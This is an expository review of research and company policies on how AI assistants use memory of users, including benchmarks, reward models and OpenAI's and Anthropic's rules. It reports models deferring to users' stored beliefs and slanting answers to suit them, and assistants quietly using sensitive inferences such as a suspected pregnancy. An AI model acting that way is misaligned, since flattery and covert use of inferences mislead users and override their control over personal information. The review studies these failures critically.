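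Another participant had a presentation to finish and asked when to work on it. The model suggested starting around noon because its memory listed that as the participant's most productive time. The suggestion was accurate, relevant and harmless, yet the participant much preferred the answer generated without memory. That answer was also longer and included a run-through in the evening and a final check the next morning. The participant gave no reason, so the use of memory may not have caused the preference.

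People weren't entirely consistent, either. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time, or 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better. The researchers used only such clear preferences, 291 in all, for the next part of the study.

### Predicting what people will prefer

The researchers used the clear preferences to train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use such programs to train assistants, so an assistant can pick up its reward model's mistakes about people.

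A language model first looked at examples of participants' choices and proposed criteria that might explain them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had twelve features of each comparison. They then fitted a weight to each feature and combined them:

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Here p is the probability that the person prefers the answer with memory. Each x is the value of one feature, such as how much longer that answer is, and each w is that feature's weight. b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, as in TalkTuner's probes.

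Three of the features concern memory:

- *Memory relevance* is how well the retrieved memories suit the query, judged without looking at either answer. Its weight was +0.386.
- *Assumption proportionality* is whether the memories justify what the answer assumes about the person. Its weight was +0.323.
- *Unwarranted personal assumptions* is how far an answer goes beyond what the query establishes about the person. Its weight was -0.201.

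An increase of one standard deviation in relevance raised the odds of preferring the answer with memory by about 47%, while the same increase in unwarranted assumptions lowered them by about 18%. But the two largest weights were for features unrelated to memory. People preferred answers with more headings (+0.646) and longer answers (+0.571).

The reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people it had not been trained on. Always guessing "without memory" would have been right 55.0% of the time. The model reached 62.5% with only the three memory features and 67.0% with only the other nine. None of the twelve features records whether an answer explicitly mentions a memory, so the model can't show whether mentioning one made a difference.

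### Why automatic judges like memory too much

In the clear comparisons, people chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, asked to predict their choices, picked it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork, a widely available reward model, picked it 81.1% of the time. When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input but kept the answers the same, its figure dropped to 19.6%, so the bias came from having the memories in the input.

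A likely reason is that a judge with a list of facts about someone can easily check whether an answer matches them, but not whether the person wanted them mentioned. Telling GPT-5.2 to value appropriate restraint, and not to reward personal references for their own sake, raised its accuracy only from 58.1% to 59.6%.

This bias would probably have counted against the more restrained answers in Guo and colleagues' test, so it doesn't explain their result. It matters more for developers, who could easily train an assistant to draw on memory more than people want if they rely on judges like these.

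### Preferring an answer is not the same as feeling wronged

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures which answer people prefer, and people can dislike an answer without feeling that anyone has overstepped. The participant with the presentation may simply have wanted a fuller plan. Someone could also prefer an answer that used her medical history because it was better, and still wish the assistant had never kept that history. The researchers warn against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect or keep personal information.

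The design also left out most of what might make people feel wronged. The researchers told participants and ChatGPT to exclude sensitive information. Participants had reviewed their own profiles, so little in them could surprise them, and they knew from the instructions that the answers differed in how they used memory. The researchers also chose the 15 pairs per person in which memory made the biggest difference. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often memory improves everyday answers, and they can't show how people would react to an unexpected remark about their health.

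### How irrelevant memories get into answers

The failures in these studies are often over-personalization, which means bringing user information into an answer where it is irrelevant, repetitive, flattering or out of place. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens, using 1,700 test questions built around the long conversation histories of 20 speakers.

The process starts with retrieval. Many memory systems convert the user's question and each stored memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetch the memories whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some memory is always the closest, even when none is related to the question. Hu and colleagues found that these systems fetched many memories even for questions unrelated to the user's interests, such as a question about the web protocol HTTP from someone who mostly talked about cooking.

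The model then gives those memories too much weight. As it produces each word, a language model assigns a weight, called attention, to each piece of the preceding text. Adjusted for length, the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what influenced an answer, but the answers showed the same tendency, becoming more alike across different questions and more likely to agree with the user.

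On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for restraint when it had no memory, which is expected because it had no memories to misuse. It scored 77.6 with a simple retrieval system and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate one. Hu and colleagues found that the more sophisticated memory systems generally did worse. Across all the models and systems, adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

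Better retrieval alone won't solve this. Some test questions resembled the user's interests but weren't about the user, so the retrieved memories were similar to the question and still didn't belong in the answer. Hu and colleagues also tried having the model check or condense the memories before answering. The methods that improved restraint most, by up to 20%, also reduced performance on a separate test of useful recall by as much as 8.5%.

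*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found a related tendency inside the models. Words already in a model's input become more likely to appear in its answer. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, a model with irrelevant memories became more likely to write words such as "reunion" and "lively", and its suggestions drifted towards a party.

In practice, knowing and saying are harder to separate in a model than in a person. A person can know that a friend is ill and talk about something else all evening, but a model given the same fact has a measurable tendency to bring it up. The surest way to prevent this is to withhold that memory from the model for that question.

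### Measuring restraint

Three other benchmarks test whether models can refrain from using a memory. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores show where models had trouble up to the summer of 2026.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories along with a question. Two hundred cases tested whether a model would bring a memory from one part of life into another where it didn't belong, which is close to what contextual integrity would count as a breach. Another 200 tested whether it would defer to a belief or self-image recorded in memory when the question called for an objective answer. A further 100 questions required a memory, to catch models that did well by ignoring all of them.

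| Failure rate | Unrelated memory intrudes | Defers to stored beliefs | Fails to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than a user would see in everyday conversation because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. In the first two columns, a model also counted as failing if any one of three attempts went wrong. The rates are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 kept unrelated memories out better than the others but also missed more of the helpful ones.

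Passing on only memories that were very similar to the question eliminated the intrusions, but it raised the average failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%.

Neither "knowing" nor "saying" describes the problem of deferring to stored beliefs well. An assistant that remembers a user is proud of her instinct for investments might go easy on a bad plan without ever mentioning her pride. She might not mind the assistant remembering this, and nothing in the answer would alert her to it. A rule against mentioning personal facts would not prevent this harm.

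Feng and colleagues compared models with people on their benchmark, RPEval, which pairs a request with a stored preference. The task is to decide whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%. When GPT-5 saw several irrelevant preferences at once, it never rejected the whole set.

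Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. That fits the three larger models, but the weakest of the four did worst. The conclusion also fits poorly with PersistBench, where GPT-5.2 had the fewest intrusions of any model, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

They also proposed a remedy that resembles how people interpret each other. The model predicts how the user would have phrased the request if she had wanted the preference applied, and compares that with what she wrote. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so. This method, combined with an estimate of what the user probably wants in general, fixed about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

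### A benchmark that assumes the trouble is in saying

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, covers much more of a person's life. Researchers at Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT built 200 artificial users from more than a million anonymized records of social media activity, and gave each one posts, messages, a calendar and chatbot conversations. Some of the users were also going through something painful, such as a miscarriage or a divorce.

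The models could read a user's whole history, rely on a written memory of it, or search files. Two tasks measure restraint most directly. One consists of general questions that need no personalization, and the other tests whether the model can help without bringing up the painful event.

| Restraint score (out of 100) | General questions | Painful events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, searching files | 87.3 | 73.1 |
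| GPT-5.5, whole history | 85.2 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.5, written memory | 77.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, whole history | 75.1 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written memory | 78.0 | 60.2 |

Condensing the history into a written memory greatly reduced Gemini's over-personalization about painful events but not GPT-5.5's. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues put 40 posts about sensitive events back alongside the written memory. Over-personalization increased in both models, and more in Gemini, whereas adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference. Gemini seems particularly prone to using raw posts about such events. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5, by contrast, treats anything in a written profile as safe to reuse.

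Under the scoring rules for some tasks, an answer fails outright if it uses "creepy framing", such as telling the user "I know you like X". In another task, the user has a hidden motive, such as a private worry about health or money. The model does well if its answer serves that motive without naming it, and the best configuration scored 65.5.

This benchmark rewards an assistant for silently using something the user never stated and penalizes it for saying it. That is a reasonable guess about what people find creepy, but the users are artificial, so none of them could object. Guo and colleagues' warning about covert use counts against this guess, as does the reaction of the ChatGPT users who called an inference an overstep because it concerned a part of life they didn't use ChatGPT for. An assistant that scored perfectly on this task would tailor its answers to a woman's money worries without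 giving her any sign that it had inferred them.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies here holds an assistant's knowledge fixed and varies only whether the assistant mentions it. *Tailored to you* randomly assigned people to chatbots that kept or received different amounts of personal data, so it varied what the chatbots knew. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* varied how much and how openly the model used its memories, but changed both at once. Monteiro and colleagues' participants read the inferences in a researcher's tool rather than hearing them from an assistant in conversation, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Kim, Barasz and John came closest by varying only the explanation beside an ad, but people who saw no explanation also didn't know what information the advertiser had used.

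An experiment on assistants would have to avoid that problem by telling all participants at the start what the assistant knows. Suppose they each read a list of stored facts, including one about their health, and confirm that it is right. They then ask for a plan for a weekend in Lisbon, and all get the same route with few hills. For a third of them, the assistant adds that it took their recent illness into account. Another third get the route without that sentence. The rest watch the health fact being deleted before they ask, and also get the route without the sentence.

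Any difference between the first two groups would come from the assistant saying the fact. The last two groups would read identical answers, so any difference between them would come from the assistant knowing the fact, or from participants suspecting that it had shaped the route. To separate these two causes, the researchers could later tell half of the second group that the assistant had used the fact and the other half that it had not, as long as each statement was true. The route would have to be one that a healthy visitor might also get, because otherwise people who had watched the fact disappear would wonder whether it was really gone.

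Participants should rate how useful the answer was separately from whether the assistant overstepped, since people may well want the flat route and resent the reason for it. If only the group whose health fact was deleted was comfortable, a button that just stops an assistant from mentioning an illness would hide the knowledge people objected to without removing it.

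## What developers now tell their assistants to do

Several AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026. In August 2026 Anthropic announced which subjects Claude may keep in memory, and in October OpenAI added instructions to the Model Spec on how its models should handle what they know about a user. Anthropic would keep the illness of the woman with the sick-leave note out of Claude's memory unless she opted in, whereas OpenAI's new instructions let the model use more of its own judgment about when the illness is relevant.

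### How much an inference may change

The Model Spec covers ChatGPT and the models OpenAI offers to outside developers. The version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth since May 2024, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but concedes that they "do not yet fully reflect" it, so users may not get the behaviour it describes.

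Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has one of five levels of authority. Nothing anyone says in a conversation can override a "root" rule. Only OpenAI can change "system" rules, developers can change "developer" rules, and users can override "user" rules by saying so. The model can set aside the weakest rules, called guidelines, without anyone asking. The October 2025 version listed user history among the things that could override a guideline, so a conclusion drawn from old chats could change how the model behaved (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also promised that personalization in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, would never override anything above the guideline level.

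System rules can vary with the user's age, and users can't override them. If OpenAI mistook an adult for a teenager, she couldn't lift the stricter rules for teenagers just by objecting in the chat.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision that dealt with teenagers, unsupported premises and the model's own limits. The October revision added a subsection, "consider context carefully", which covers memories, files and search results as well as the conversation.

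### What GPT should do with a memory

Under the new subsection of the Model Spec, GPT (the Spec's current name for the model) should carry earlier preferences and corrections forward so that users needn't repeat them. But "it should not use or mention context merely because it is available" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). GPT has to weigh the benefit of using the information against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience. The "Half Moon Bay" sign in Willison's dog picture would fail this test.

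GPT should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. ChatGPT's old note "User likes Nirvana" would break this rule, because the user had only asked for similar bands. GPT also shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study complained about this when she protested that she had "only asked you one time."

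Another rule forbids GPT from claiming that it has stored, deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know whether it has. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports from OpenAI's help pages that a memory summary built from a deleted conversation can remain for another 30 days. If the woman deletes the chat about her sick-leave note and asks the next day whether ChatGPT has forgotten it, GPT may have to say that it can't tell, which users may find unsatisfying.

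Preferences that GPT infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. A user who usually wants short answers should therefore get a long one when she asks for it. The right response is less obvious when the earlier preference was itself an instruction. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI example in which a user who once told GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a violation to simply place the order, which ignores his earlier request, or to flatly refuse, which gives that request too much weight. GPT should ask whether he wants to make an exception or wait a while before deciding.

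GPT should also ask, or at least state its assumptions, when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should check with her if the bank details on a bill have changed.

In most other cases, the user may not notice that GPT used a memory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sums up part of the subsection as an instruction to work information in "silently or naturally" where possible. But Cornelißen reports two rules that limit silent use: users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, and GPT should fully and accurately answer questions about how it used context.

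The woman who got better answers from TalkTuner after posing as a man had this worry. The dashboard let her test it, but a ChatGPT user would have to suspect that something about her had affected the answer, and then ask. Even then, she might not find out, because ChatGPT's list of sources can be incomplete.

### A private answer and an email to colleagues

OpenAI has also adopted Nissenbaum's term. According to Cornelißen, the new version requires "contextual integrity", because information that belongs in a private answer to the user may be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document. In OpenAI's example, a user who told GPT about her pregnancy in an earlier conversation now wants a draft for her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

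Unlike Target's customers, this user stated the fact herself, and the danger is that GPT will reveal it to someone new. A rule about who may be told a fact wouldn't settle whether Target should have inferred a woman's pregnancy or used it to sell to her.

The rule about audiences also doesn't settle whether GPT may take the illness of the woman with the sick-leave note into account when she asks about a promotion, since the answer goes only to her. But her illness is a sensitive subject, so under the rule on sensitive information, GPT should probably say that it is taking the illness into account or ask whether it should.

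A new default on social norms extends this care to other people. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT should consider those who appear in its work or rely on it, and follow the social and professional norms of the setting. Suppose a user once told ChatGPT about a coworker's divorce and now wants a birthday message for him. GPT should leave the divorce out even though the user never marked it as private. OpenAI also requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This was a root-level rule in August and is now a user-level one.

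### Predicting what someone will want

An assistant that knows a person well can predict what she would choose if she thought about it longer. OpenAI wants GPT to use such predictions without acting on them as if they were her decisions. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that she may regret it and help her reflect, but she decides whether to send it.

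In the promotion case, GPT may have good grounds to predict that the woman would regret taking on more work while she is ill. It can raise her workload as something to consider, but it shouldn't favour staying in her current job without saying so. Using an inference without mentioning it therefore seems acceptable for small conveniences, such as the format of an answer, but much less so when the inference could change an important choice.

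OpenAI has a stricter default for opinions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that GPT should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It shouldn't assume that a user wants a perspective because it thinks she would like to hear it. If GPT concludes from a user's chats that she is conservative, it still shouldn't slant its account of a tax proposal to suit her. This rule addresses the most common failure in PersistBench, deference to stored beliefs.

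### Anthropic's list of subjects

Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude now has the same memory in ordinary chats and in Cowork, an agent that carries out multistep jobs. It adds topics to that memory during a conversation rather than summarizing the conversation afterwards.

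Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* sets out three sets of rules, which depend on the subject.

| Subject | What Claude's memory does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters, such as work projects | Stores them by default |
| Health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects | Stores them only if the user opts in |
| Social Security and other government ID numbers, criminal history, immigration status, and anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy | Never stores them |

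A user who is tired of explaining her gluten allergy, for instance, can switch on a setting called "include sensitive topics in memory". Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something on one of these subjects. It doesn't save what she said before she switched the setting on. If she asks it to remember something from the last group, such as her immigration status, it tells her it can't.

The notices let a user catch a sensitive entry when Claude creates it. If the woman with the sick-leave note opted in and Claude recorded a chronic illness, she would learn of it that day rather than when a later answer reflected it. Anthropic doesn't promise such notices for ordinary subjects. Its help page lists working style among the things Claude remembers, so Claude could record that she always finishes her work before she rests. She would have to open her memory settings to find out. Participants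 in Monteiro and colleagues' study often objected to ordinary inferences like this one.

A list of subjects can also miss entries that reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. According to Anthropic, Claude remembers the people and places in a user's life. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, as the European Court of Justice recognized in the Lithuanian case, and a weekly appointment at a particular clinic can reveal an illness. Anthropic says it applies safeguards to memory and evaluates them, but they would need to cover what each entry implies as well as what it mentions.

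Keeping a subject out of memory doesn't remove it from old conversations. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* says that saved memory is separate from the feature that lets Claude search past chats. A search may therefore still turn up the sick-leave chat, even though Claude never saved the illness as a topic. Pausing memory keeps the existing entries but stops Claude from using them or making new ones. Resetting it permanently deletes the entries, including those for projects.

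The shared memory also makes it more important for Claude to consider who will read what it writes. In Anthropic's example, Cowork can draft an update for a user's manager because its memory of her chats already includes who the manager is and how she likes updates written. A user who turns on sensitive topics for her recipes also makes that memory available to the agent that writes to her manager.

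The announcement includes nothing like OpenAI's instruction to leave a pregnancy out of a draft for colleagues. Anthropic's constitution would presumably guide Claude in that case. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue, with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. A model trained on the constitution's approach has to infer, without a specific rule, that mentioning the pregnancy would be wrong. That may work better in situations nobody foresaw, but users have less to cite when they think Claude has made a mistake.

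### Which steps the rules reach

Anthropic's rules mainly limit what Claude stores, while OpenAI's mainly limit what GPT uses and mentions.

| Step | OpenAI's context rules | Anthropic's memory rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Apply to information GPT already has | Let users pause memory, though Claude still reads what they type |
| Infer | Require GPT to distinguish its conclusions from what the user said | Set no limit on what Claude concludes while answering |
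| Store | Stop one-off requests from becoming lasting preferences | Exclude sensitive subjects unless the user opts in, and a few altogether |
| Use | Require a benefit that outweighs the risks, and put explicit instructions first | Make saved topics available in both chat and Cowork |
| Mention | Require a reason and a suitable audience | Provide a notice when Claude saves something sensitive, but don't cover its answers |

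These rules don't forbid either company's model from drawing particular conclusions about a user. That is understandable, because even simple tasks require some inference. But Rumbold and Wilson think a person may sometimes object to the inference itself, and the rules don't help someone with that objection until a later step.

The gap is widest for guesses that a model makes within one conversation and never stores. Anthropic's memory rules don't apply to them, but OpenAI's do in principle, since the current conversation counts as context. If GPT guessed from a user's spelling that she was poor and left direct flights out of its suggestions for Hawaii, much as the model behind TalkTuner did, it would be treating its own conclusion as something she had told it.

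But GPT can follow the rule only if it recognizes when it has guessed. Chen and colleagues needed probes to detect such guesses, and a model that never puts a guess into words may be unable to report it when asked. The rule against guessing which opinions a user wants to hear is easier to check. Testers can ask the same political question in the style of different users and see whether the answer changes. They could run the same test for flights, but only if they thought to do it.

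### Easy examples and hard cases

Mowshowitz compared the new Model Spec with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. He did not object to the rules on context. His main new criticism was that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do when considerations conflict.

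The pregnancy example seems open to this criticism. Nobody would defend announcing a user's pregnancy to her colleagues in a draft she wanted for another purpose, and a careful clerk would also question a change of bank details without being told to. The lava cake example is better because the user's two requests conflict.

A harder case would be a user who may be pregnant but hasn't said so. Suppose she has asked ChatGPT about nausea and folic acid, and now wants a weekend of wine tasting in Lisbon. If ChatGPT plans the tastings without comment, it may withhold a warning she needs. If it asks whether she is pregnant, it reveals a guess she may find intrusive, and if it quietly replaces the vineyards with museums, it makes the choice for her. It could mention in passing that most vineyards also offer something for people who aren't drinking. That might help her without revealing the guess,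 but ChatGPT would still be using the guess without telling her. OpenAI's rules support parts of each answer, and an example like this would show how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to weigh them.

Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI treated as guidance on style but he thinks were more than that. Removing them could affect how the model uses memories, because some painful reminders are a failure of tact. The companion that asked "are you okay?" during karaoke had a relevant and recent memory of its user's low mood, so a rule about relevance alone might not have stopped it. OpenAI's new value of acting with care may cover such cases, but it gives the model less guidance than an example would. Mowshowitz is also unhappy that OpenAI's description of what the root rules exist to prevent now emphasizes the exposure of private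 personal information and puts less emphasis on physical harm.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. OpenAI also has tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Those tests came seven months before the subsection on context, so their original results can't show whether GPT keeps a pregnancy out of an email or distinguishes a user's words from its own conclusions.

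## Which rules would respect what users expect?

Suppose the user who asked ChatGPT about nausea and folic acid without saying she was pregnant now asks for a weekend itinerary in Lisbon. An ordinary plan might include a wine tasting, raw oysters and a steep walk up to the castle. An assistant that suspects she is pregnant could ignore the suspicion, adjust the plan without saying why, adjust it and explain why, ask whether she is pregnant, or ask a neutral question such as "Is there anything I should plan around?"

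The suspicion could easily be wrong. Doctors also recommend folic acid to women who are trying to conceive, and she may have been asking for her sister. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that models can overgeneralize from limited evidence, and warns against treating inferences as reliable memories unless they are verified and users can control them. But a good rule also has to work when the inference is right, so suppose she is eight weeks pregnant and has told nobody.

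### Five rules for one itinerary

| Rule | Contextual integrity | Uncertainty | Control | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the inference | Keeps health questions out of travel plans | Gives her nothing to puzzle over | Leaves the subject to her | May waste useful knowledge |
| Use it silently | Moves health information into travel plans | Puzzles her if she notices a pattern | Makes choices for her | Fine if the plan is good |
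| Use it openly | Moves it, and shows it to anyone who reads the plan | Explains how the assistant knew | Lets her argue, but not keep the subject closed | Useful, and any unease may fade |
| Ask about it | Raises health where she had not | Leaves her wondering why it asked | Lets her refuse, but only after revealing the guess | Worthwhile if the answer would change the plan |
| Ask a neutral question | Lets her supply the information for this trip | Has an obvious purpose | Lets her choose what to say | Costs a little effort and may miss something |

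An assistant that ignores the inference would be following a rule similar to an instruction used in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which studies assistants with lasting memory. The instruction lets an assistant use what people previously asked for, tried or preferred. But the assistant can't presuppose personal attributes such as age, income or disability, or ask people to confirm them, unless they raise them in the current conversation. Pregnancy isn't on the list, but the same rule could cover it. The drawback is that the woman may get a plan that includes oysters, and then have to cross them out herself or explain why she can't eat them.

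Silent use spares her that work. A sceptic would probably prefer it because the user gets a better weekend and nothing upsets her. But a plan with no wine, no shellfish and frequent places to sit down may tell her what the assistant suspects. Guo and colleagues point out that an indirect reference can breach a boundary even if the assistant never states the sensitive fact. If the guess is wrong, she gets a duller weekend without finding out why.

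If the assistant uses its guess openly, she can correct it. The assistant might write, "I've left out alcohol because your earlier questions suggested you might be pregnant." But people forward itineraries to the friends they are travelling with, so her friends might read the guess too. She may also not want to discuss the pregnancy while planning a holiday. Guo and colleagues say that a past disclosure is not a standing invitation to return to the subject, and this woman never disclosed the pregnancy.

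Asking a user "Are you pregnant?" reveals the inference almost as clearly as stating it would, though asking seems more respectful than assuming. If she refuses to answer, the assistant may take that as a yes, so she may have to lie to keep the pregnancy private.

The neutral question lets her answer "I'm not drinking" without giving a reason. The assistant then knows what to avoid and can plan the weekend without knowing that she is pregnant. She may forget to mention something relevant, but the assistant can reduce that risk by offering everyone the same examples, such as food, alcohol, walking and budget.

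The assistant has to ask everyone, though. If it asked only people it suspected of being pregnant, asking would be a silent use of the inference, and users who learned the pattern could work out what the question meant. To avoid slowing people down, the assistant can send a draft first and put the question at the end. The draft can also offer alternatives to the wine tasting. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec similarly calls for GPT to address the different possible meanings of an ambiguous question, if possible.

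The first three accounts therefore support asking the neutral question, and a sceptic can object only that it takes extra effort and occasionally misses a detail. These conclusions follow from the theories, and an experiment could still show that users prefer another rule.

### When software should act, ask or wait

The best rule also depends on how confident the assistant is and how much its help is worth. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) explained how software could weigh both. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that examined the email a user had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

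In the simplest version, the program either acts or waits, and the user either wants its help or doesn't. A designer assigns a value, called a utility, to each of the four combinations. If p is the probability that she wants help, the expected values are:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The program should act when the expected value of acting is higher than that of not acting. Its threshold for acting is the probability that the user wants help at which the two values are equal. This threshold changes with the circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating, because an unwanted interruption does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without wanted help is worse.

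To apply this to the pregnancy, let p be the probability that the woman is pregnant. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that mentioning the pregnancy is worth +10 if the assistant is right and −5 if it is wrong, and that silence is worth 0. The assistant should mention it when:

10p − 5(1 − p) > 0

This holds when p is above one third. The only downside here is the risk of being wrong, which shrinks as confidence grows. An assistant following this rule would speak up more often as its guesses improved.

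Now add a breach cost, c, for revealing an inference that she didn't expect the assistant to make or raise. She bears this cost whether the inference is right or wrong, so the condition becomes:

10p − 5(1 − p) − c > 0, or p > (5 + c) / 15

If c is 4, the assistant should speak only when it is more than 60% confident. If c is 12, the threshold is above 1, so no level of confidence is enough, because even a certain inference would gain 10 and lose 12. Better accuracy can eliminate the loss from mistakes, but it doesn't change c.

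A defender of Horvitz could fairly object that adding c counts the breach twice, because his p is the probability that a user wants the service and so already reflects whether the woman would welcome a mention of her pregnancy. Even so, a better pregnancy detector wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that she is pregnant, and 30% of pregnant users in her position would welcome the remark. The probability that she is pregnant and would welcome it is 0.95 × 0.3, or 28.5%, which is below one third. Complete certainty about the pregnancy would raise it only to 30%.

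An assistant that reads more of a user's chats might learn whether she is pregnant but not whether she wants to talk about it. *Vision* (2026) argues that assistants should consider what they are uncertain about and whether further interaction would resolve it. For example, a home assistant might adjust the lights by itself in a familiar situation but only suggest the change in a new one.

The system built by Monteiro and colleagues scored confidence and sensitivity separately. The inference in their example was that the woman with the sick-leave note felt under pressure to work while ill. The system scored it 78% for confidence and 84% for sensitivity. A developer might use a sensitivity score to help set c, but Monteiro and colleagues caution that theirs is only an estimate.

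### Why asking can be the worst option

Horvitz also gave software the option of asking users whether they want an action. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, but helps less than doing the right thing immediately. Asking therefore tends to be best when confidence that the user wants the action is moderate, doing nothing when it is low, and acting when it is high.

Suppose that asking the woman directly is worth +7 if she is pregnant and −2 if she isn't. Without a breach penalty, the assistant should stay silent below 22% confidence, ask between 22% and 50%, and mention the pregnancy above 50%. But a direct question reveals the inference, so it should carry the same breach penalty as a statement. If that penalty is 4, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should stay silent up to 60% and mention the pregnancy above that.

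The neutral question incurs no breach penalty if everyone gets it. Suppose we subtract 1 for the time and trouble it takes, and half of pregnant users respond with something that improves the plan by 10. Asking is then worth +4 on average if the user is pregnant and −1 if she isn't. The table shows the best choice at each level of confidence with this option included.

| Breach cost | Stay silent | Ask a neutral question | Ask directly | Mention the pregnancy |
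|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 20% | 20% to 25% | 25% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 4 | Below 20% | 20% to 80% | Never | Above 80% |
| 12 | Below 20% | Above 20% | Never | Never |

The neutral question is more valuable than these figures indicate, because it may also bring up a bad knee or a nut allergy. If one user in ten mentions something of that kind, and knowing it improves the plan by 10, the question is worth asking even when the assistant has no reason to suspect a pregnancy, which is another reason to ask everyone.

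However, an assistant doesn't need to ask a question for every task. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Proactive Service Agents* that a question has no informational value if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant believes, is allowed to do or does next, though asking might still be polite. For example, someone who wants a museum's opening hours should just get them.

### A cost or a limit?

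If a breach is only a penalty to weigh against benefits, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If a company values a correct mention at 100 rather than 10, the assistant should speak at about 16% confidence, even with a breach penalty of 12. A company that overestimates how helpful its suggestions are will therefore reveal too much while believing it has taken privacy into account.

Tang and colleagues extend Horvitz's approach to AI agents and propose a safeguard against this. The agent first rules out every action the user hasn't authorized, however useful, and any action too likely to cause severe harm. It then scores the rest with a formula that subtracts separate penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and loss of privacy, and chooses the best. It can always stay silent, which leaves it the chance to help later.

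A record outside the model would list what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. The record would change only when the user gives verified consent, changes its scope or withdraws it. The agent couldn't treat a user's acceptance of one suggestion as permission for the next. It could ask for permission, but only in general terms, because asking "May I take your pregnancy into account?" would already reveal the inference.

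The four accounts differ on how to set the penalty c and whether there should also be a limit. Contextual integrity and the control account support a limit, at least for sensitive inferences. The ambiguity account implies that c should fall if the assistant explains how it arrived at the information and what it will do. A sceptic would base c mainly on harm and expect it to fall as people get used to personalization.

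It is also hard to estimate c from what users do. Tang and colleagues note that an agent can see when people reject a bad suggestion, but it can't see whether they needed help when it stayed silent. Accepting a suggestion also doesn't show that someone approves of the inference behind it, since people who feel resigned may accept it too.

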